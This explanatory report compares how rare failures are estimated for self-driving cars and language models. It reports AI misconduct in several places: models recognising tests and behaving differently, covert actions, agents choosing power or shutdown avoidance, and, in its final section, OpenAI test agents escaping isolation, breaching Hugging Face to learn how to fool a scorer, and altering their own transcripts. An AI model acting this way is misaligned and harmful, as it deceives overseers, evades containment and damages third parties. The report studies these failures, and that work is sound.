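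Feng and his colleagues then tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. They reported that their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. If the same gain applied to deaths, which they did not show, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles.

### What the simulator leaves out

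The speed-up applies only to calculating the crash rate in simulated traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in three times as often as simulated ones, the estimated crash rate is a third of the real rate, and more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Because the other cars in the Nature study were virtual, the study also shows little about whether cameras and laser sensors would have detected real ones.

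Simulated drivers may also react to a robotaxi differently than real drivers do. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record. A simulator in which drivers always brake in time behind a hesitant robotaxi would miss many of these collisions.

Simulations also omit events that nobody put into the model. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids human mistakes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make, since crashes between human drivers include none of those.

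### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages the company published.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
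| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The difference between three crashes and 58 is far too large to be luck, even though three is a small number. At 95% confidence, a count of three is consistent with an expected number as high as about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than 58.

The "human drivers" baseline uses police-reported crashes and covers everyone driving passenger vehicles on the same kinds of streets in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury rate in its San Francisco baseline is more than three times the one for Phoenix. Waymo also raises the any-injury baseline to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

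Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its employees have described the methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction has been steady through the many software changes between then and 2026, which is a fair argument for pooling the versions when estimating injury rates.

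The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached similar results in its own comparison over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction for crashes of all kinds was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than people did.

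The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

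Critics also object that the baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Waymo also can't adjust the baseline for the time of day. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that no car is truly self-driving, because remote operators watch over all of them. If so, Waymo's record reflects the performance of both the cars and the operators.

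### Do the miles support a claim about deaths?

Waymo's road miles don't yet show whether its cars reduce deaths, and Waymo agrees. It includes deaths in the "serious injury or death" category but publishes no separate comparison for them, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo will need a billion miles.

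Even 271.3 million miles without a death would only rule out death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national average. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death counts in its record because the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, for both human drivers and self-driving cars. The national average is also a poor baseline for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

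Koopman's figure of a billion miles is cautious if Waymo is much safer than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate is 80% below theirs. After 578 million miles, it would have an 87% chance of no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At its present pace, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the start of 2028, counting all versions of the software together. The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it isn't a direct measurement of that rate.

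### Uber in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

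A safety driver was behind the wheel but looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction in the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Watching a machine that rarely needs help is hard. Cummings found that people's brain activity dropped about 20 minutes into a four-hour simulated drive, even when they were in charge of the car.

Uber's cars had driven roughly three million test miles. At the death rate for human drivers, the chance of a death over that distance is about 3%. More miles would have revealed the fault, but only through another collision or through near misses that someone studied. Pushing a bicycle across a test track at night would probably have revealed it in an afternoon, while a simulator whose pedestrians always used crosswalks would have missed it.

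### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to make such situations safer. The pedestrian was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company later admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging.

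Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without a fix, a similar collision causing serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, so the chance of one happening by then was between 5% and 39%. More miles would have revealed this fault too, but only after someone was injured. Simulation could have revealed it without an injury if testers had let the run continue after the impact to see what the car did next.

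### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote operator to confirm. The operators fell behind on a surge of these requests, and cars stopped in the road, blocking traffic. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

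Remote operators can quickly fall behind. In an invented example with 800 cars, if each car needs help once every ten hours and each answer takes a minute, one or two operators are busy at a time. If each car needs help every five minutes, 160 are busy. The operators are the backup for every car, and a power cut is a common cause that makes all the cars need them at once.

More ordinary miles would not have revealed this problem, because it depended on how many cars needed help at once. Waymo said its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so individual cars could mostly handle them alone. Testers could have studied the problem by sending the operators many simulated requests at the same time. Comparing the cars' crashes with those of human drivers would not show the problem afterwards either, because a parked robotaxi that blocks a fire engine doesn't count as a crash.

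### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces this to the 20 August version of the cars' software. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. The new version changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do, and it sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

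Miles driven before August could not have revealed the problem, because it did not yet exist. Waymo deployed the version widely in mid-September, and the first known case came soon after, on 22 September. Miles driven during the summer holidays would have been a poor test because so few school buses were on the road. None of the cases ended in a collision, so they did not affect the crash comparison.

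Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed the recall in December. But schools in Austin reported five more cases in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote operator a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The operator wrongly answered "No," and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). People make this mistake on the road too, as five other vehicles also passed that bus.

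On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, though schools were closed for the summer for more than two of those months.

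## Language models: estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

People send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Waymo, by comparison, took years to log 271.3 million driverless miles. A safety test of a language model typically uses a few hundred or a few thousand queries. If 3,000 queries produce no dangerous answers, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above one in 1,000. At ChatGPT's volume, a failure rate of one in 1,000 could still mean 2.5 million dangerous answers a day.

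Most programs give the same output every time they receive the same input, but a language model usually doesn't. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A failure can therefore be rare because the query is rare, such as an odd wording that gets a dangerous answer almost every time, or because the answer is rare, as when the model handles an ordinary query properly 9,999 times and badly once. Testers look for the first kind of failure by trying more queries, and for the second by repeating the same query.

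### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how a model will behave over many more queries. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a tester draws only one answer per query, a query with an elicitation probability of one in a million almost always looks the same as a query with a probability of zero. But if a thousand test queries include one with a probability of one in a million, a larger set will probably include some with higher probabilities.

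Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The largest value in a test of 1,000 queries is a rough estimate of Q(1,000). To predict Q(n) for larger n, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like the worst flood in a century. For many distributions, the highest scores follow a nearly straight line:

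ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries have high scores. At Q(n) the fraction is 1/n, and solving for Q(n) gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

So each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If we write Q(n) as a power of ten and ignore the minus sign, so that 10⁻⁸ has an exponent of 8, the exponent shrinks by that same factor at every step. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75.

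| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

Answering each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no failures. But if the line holds at larger scales, answering a billion queries once each would produce about 30. Around four-fifths of those failures would come from queries rarer than one in 10,000, and the test had less than a 10% chance of including such a query. The forecast is also sensitive to the slope. A factor of 0.8 instead of 0.75 would give about 13 failures, and 0.65 would give about 175. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores in the test, so a few unusual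 queries can change the slope.

The researchers tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of them, forecast the results for up to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

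| Forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The line is clearly better than the bell curve, and it errs in the safer direction. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases and 72% across all settings. If the figure for all settings covers the same forecasts as the typical error of a factor of 50, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

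For most of these results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. This shortcut takes little computation but leaves out every other way the model could give the same information. In a more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

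The researchers tested their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, because the line on a logarithmic graph would only need to be a little longer, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

### Rare answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the range of answers a model can give to a fixed query. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without using tricks to get around safety training. They first took one answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

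| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which also speeds up simulated driving tests. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. These weights are more trustworthy than those used in driving tests, because a language model supplies the probability of every token it writes, whereas nobody knows exactly how often real drivers cut in.

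With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling has only a 5% chance of producing even one answer that rare in 500 attempts. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which allows only a rough check for answers this rare. One harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Some of their estimates are far too low to check this way. For Phi-4, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer to one request at 5 in a trillion. When another model reworded that request 25 ways, the chance for the worst version came out at 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when someone else words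 the same request differently.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with extreme value theory to cover both rare queries and rare answers. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, the test was fairly easy, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

### Building the copy step by step

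Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to make their altered copy, and these are hard to collect when such answers are extremely rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the copy in many small steps. Each step makes the rare event somewhat more likely, guided by a signal that changes even before the event has occurred. The method also limits how far the copy moves from the original, because large differences make the weights uneven and the estimate unreliable.

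They tested this on harmless events, mostly whether a small model would write a particular token in a short text. They could calculate the true probability of such events precisely from the model's token probabilities, even at one in a billion. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million in 50-token GPT-2 texts, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed 92 million. Even including the computing needed to prepare the copy, ordinary sampling would have taken about 950 times as much. For common events, preparing the copy takes more computing than it saves. Estimating the probability of one event, which was 2.6 in 1,000, took about 59 times as much computing as ordinary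 sampling.

The savings also shrank for more complicated events. When the text had to contain three particular tokens in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11. A model can write a harmful answer in far more ways than it can arrange three tokens, so the savings for real failures may be smaller still.

The copy can also miss some of the ways an event can happen, just as the driving simulator left out pedestrians stepping from behind vans. Yang and colleagues monitor how uneven the weights are, but they acknowledge that this can't reveal a way of reaching the event that the copy never produces.

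### Sampling without a second model

Liu and colleagues use only the original model. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, came from physics simulations. It follows many partly written answers at once and uses more computation on those that seem to be leading to a failure.

Suppose a tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few words. One looks worrying, so the tester makes 50 copies of it and divides its weight among them, giving each 0.0002. The tester also keeps 50 of the other 99, chosen at random, and divides the remaining weight of 0.99 among them. The model then continues all 100 independently. If five of the 50 copies end in a harmful answer and none of the others does, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0002, or one in 1,000. Ordinary sampling would have continued the worrying answer only once and probably produced no harmful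 answer.

The estimate is right on average however the tester sorts the partial answers, but the method saves effort only if the sorting is good. Liu and colleagues tried it on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Their best version, which sorted partial stories by the model's internal activations, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but sorting by how toxic the text already looked was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even with the best version, estimates from runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

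They also tried three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. These failures were much more common, from 0.25% to 3.8%. The new method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those from the method of Angell and colleagues by 31% to 129%. But ordinary sampling with 1,024 answers would have given similar or better precision for the two more common failures. The new method had a clear advantage only for the rarest failure, and even that result is uncertain because each method was run only five times.

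The poor results for Angell and colleagues' method are hard to reconcile with the 10- to 20-fold saving they reported. Liu and colleagues gave every method the same total sampling budget, which may explain part of the difference. Someone with no stake in either method would need to repeat the comparison.

### Models reachable only by queries

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's token probabilities or internal activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. The method looks for rare prompts using a formula that turns a list of random numbers into a 40-token prompt, which gives every prompt a definite probability.

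They send 1,000 such prompts, keep the tenth with the worst responses, and generate variations that do at least as badly. Then they keep the worst tenth of the new group, and so on. Each round makes the remaining prompts about ten times rarer. In one experiment, the failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000:

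0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 in 10,000

This took 3,700 prompts. That many ordinary random prompts would produce about one such response on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts. In four experiments on open models, estimates averaged over five runs agreed with those from ordinary sampling.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these aren't estimates of how often the failure happens in real use. The prompts are random strings of tokens, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. The choice of vocabulary also affects the results. One Nvidia model gave an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but 0.9% of those built from another model's. The method has so far covered only overlong and repetitive responses, which a program can detect by counting.

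### Detecting the failure

Harmful answers are harder to detect, and nobody can read millions of them, so testers generally use another language model as a judge. Suppose the true failure rate is p, the judge catches a fraction s of failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers. The measured rate is then

s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the true failure rate p is one in a million and the judge's false-alarm rate f is one in 10,000, the measured rate is about a hundred times too high, even if the judge catches every failure. To show with 95% confidence that f is below one in a million, testers would need to run the judge on three million harmless answers without a false alarm. They would also need a more reliable way than the judge to know that those answers were harmless.

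False alarms could affect the results of Angell and colleagues. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Their judge was probably more accurate, since it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally likely on every request, that implies at most about one per 50,000 answers. The rate could be higher for other models because their answers differ.

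People can remove false alarms by rereading the flagged answers. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among a huge number of answers nobody reads. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable model with bad aims might hide harm from the judge, so the failures the judge misses could be the most serious ones.

### Knowing how people will use the model

A forecast also depends on how well the test queries represent later ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new things to do with it. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI estimates how often models misbehave in simulated conversations that resemble real use. This makes the queries more realistic, but counting failures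 directly still can't measure the rarest ones.

Testers also have to decide what to look for. A judge that scores answers about chemical weapons won't detect that a model has started giving bad advice about medicines. Weighted ensemble sampling helps a little, because once testers have thought of a new definition of failure, they can apply it to answers they have already collected. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story until toxic stories were about seven times as common. Using the old samples, their better versions of weighted ensemble sampling estimated the new frequency to within about 2%, while two methods that sample from a distribution built around the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

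### Agents acting over many steps

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or editing files, and it may take thousands of them on one task. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a task of 1,000 actions has about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one.

Yang and colleagues cite the risk that an agent might delete a database as a reason for their work, but the longest texts they tested had 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single answers without extended reasoning. They propose handling longer conversations by simulating the user's replies, but this would add another model, which might be unrealistic. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing actions. They forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown on multiple-choice questions, and they caution that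 a model may behave differently when it has more freedom.

Importance sampling gets harder as tasks get longer, because small differences between the original model and its altered copy compound with each token, as they do over a long simulated drive. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this problem by using only the original model, but it requires copying half-finished tasks, including the agent's files and everything else the agent had changed. Testers would also need a judge that could spot a failure spread over many harmless-looking actions.

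### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no real consequences.

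Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of one in 10,000. Running more tests will make them more confident in that rate without correcting it. The methods above don't correct it either, because they estimate how the model responds to the test prompts.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from the user. Special training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers added or removed such reasoning, the rate changed, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Part of the reduction may therefore have come from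 the models recognising the tests, so the rates in real use could be higher.

Later results are mixed. In a 2026 study cited in the same review, Knecht and colleagues added and removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. This may not conflict with the earlier finding, because the two studies used different models and measured different behaviour. Another 2026 study, by Deckenbach and colleagues, suggests that what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. If so, searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" won't be enough to detect this effect.

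*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier trained on their internal activations could tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time using activations from the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore contain information that separates tests from real use, but they may not act on it. Nayan and colleagues found in 2026 that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

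The same paper, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

One partial remedy is to adjust the model's internal activations. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then used this method to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. They could tell that the adjustment had worked because they had trained the hidden behaviour themselves, but a tester with an unfamiliar model would not know. Testers can also reuse prompts from real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. This is harder with an agent, because testers must also imitate the files, websites and people it would deal with.

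## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and who may investigate an AI accident

Testing an AI system can cause an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into computer systems, and it had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. But the agents found one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

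According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

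In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had also let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board.

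### The signals before the breach

OpenAI's own report shows that several groups of its staff saw parts of the problem beforehand.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
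| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocked out the service, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator control | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weakness |
| 7 July | | Restarted its hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents got online again and attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
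| 19–20 July | The security tool flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, then found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The danger was harder to recognise in May than in July. In May, a few agents had left notes where they shouldn't have. By 5 July, responders knew that something had taken administrator control of a service that agents were only supposed to download software from. That was clearly serious, even without knowing what would happen to Hugging Face, but the tests restarted two days later. To its credit, OpenAI had closed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. But it hadn't changed the agents'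 tendency to look for a way out, and they then found another weakness that nobody had known about.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence about how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI studied this one closely while improving its methods.

### Testing the accident theories

Barkett and colleagues, who applied the idea of normalization of deviance to AI companies, could argue that it applies here. In a hacking test, an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. Tracing the June alert to ExploitGym may have reassured the responders, although the agents were supposed to attack only the programs they had been given.

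At NASA and Thiokol, the same people saw burned O-rings over several years, while OpenAI's signals arrived within about eight weeks and reached different people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize in early July that the message board existed or how much it mattered, so they couldn't have come to accept it.

An older theory, from the sociologist Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), fits this better. Turner argued that disasters often have a long incubation period, during which the information that could prevent them is scattered among different people. Vaughan found something similar at NASA and called it structural secrecy.

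OpenAI's report doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't explain why the on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, who could have stopped the run, or whether anyone wanted to. The company's planned changes suggest that authority was part of the problem, since they specify who must respond to an alert and who may pause a run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

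The new rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 20 false alarms to clear. After enough of these, they may start to dismiss real alarms too, and the term "normalization of deviance" would then fit.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents only partly fits the incident. Agents ended up using a service for downloading software to communicate, which is the kind of unplanned interaction he had in mind. But the system wasn't tightly coupled. OpenAI could have stopped the run at any time, and three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in.

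The incident also differs from Perrow's accidents, in which small failures happen to coincide, because these agents kept trying until they found weaknesses they could use together. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two defences will therefore understate the risk from an agent searching for a way past both, even if the defences fail independently in ordinary use.

Downer calls an accident epistemic only if it involved a false belief that was reasonable at the time. OpenAI believed that agents without direct internet access were contained. That belief may have been reasonable in April, but it was much harder to defend after the May activity and the July compromise.

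### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI invited METR to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. METR found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not used a scorer that made this check. On METR's account, better protection for the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

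OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the investigators could examine in practice, because they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The questions did not cover the staff's decision about the 27 June alert, although the alert fell within the inquiry's dates. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the part people played in the accident.

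OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

#### Evidence that nobody could read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, and these agents produced over a thousand pages of reports.

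Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR was partly using the model to investigate itself. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI agent replied that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was. METR found no sign that its AI analysts had lied, but it couldn't rule this out.

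Some of the records were also false, because agents had altered parts of more than 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious, but it could have missed subtler ones. METR's stronger evidence is that it found no failed attempts at large, invisible changes, which agents capable of making such changes would probably have left behind.

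The investigators also checked whether they had the right transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't show much more than that, because even if they had traced all 100 messages, the missing share could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three.

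#### A good precedent or a controlled one

METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, METR says it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

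METR nevertheless thinks the inquiry set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in before its own investigation was finished, gave them transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them question nine researchers. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice.

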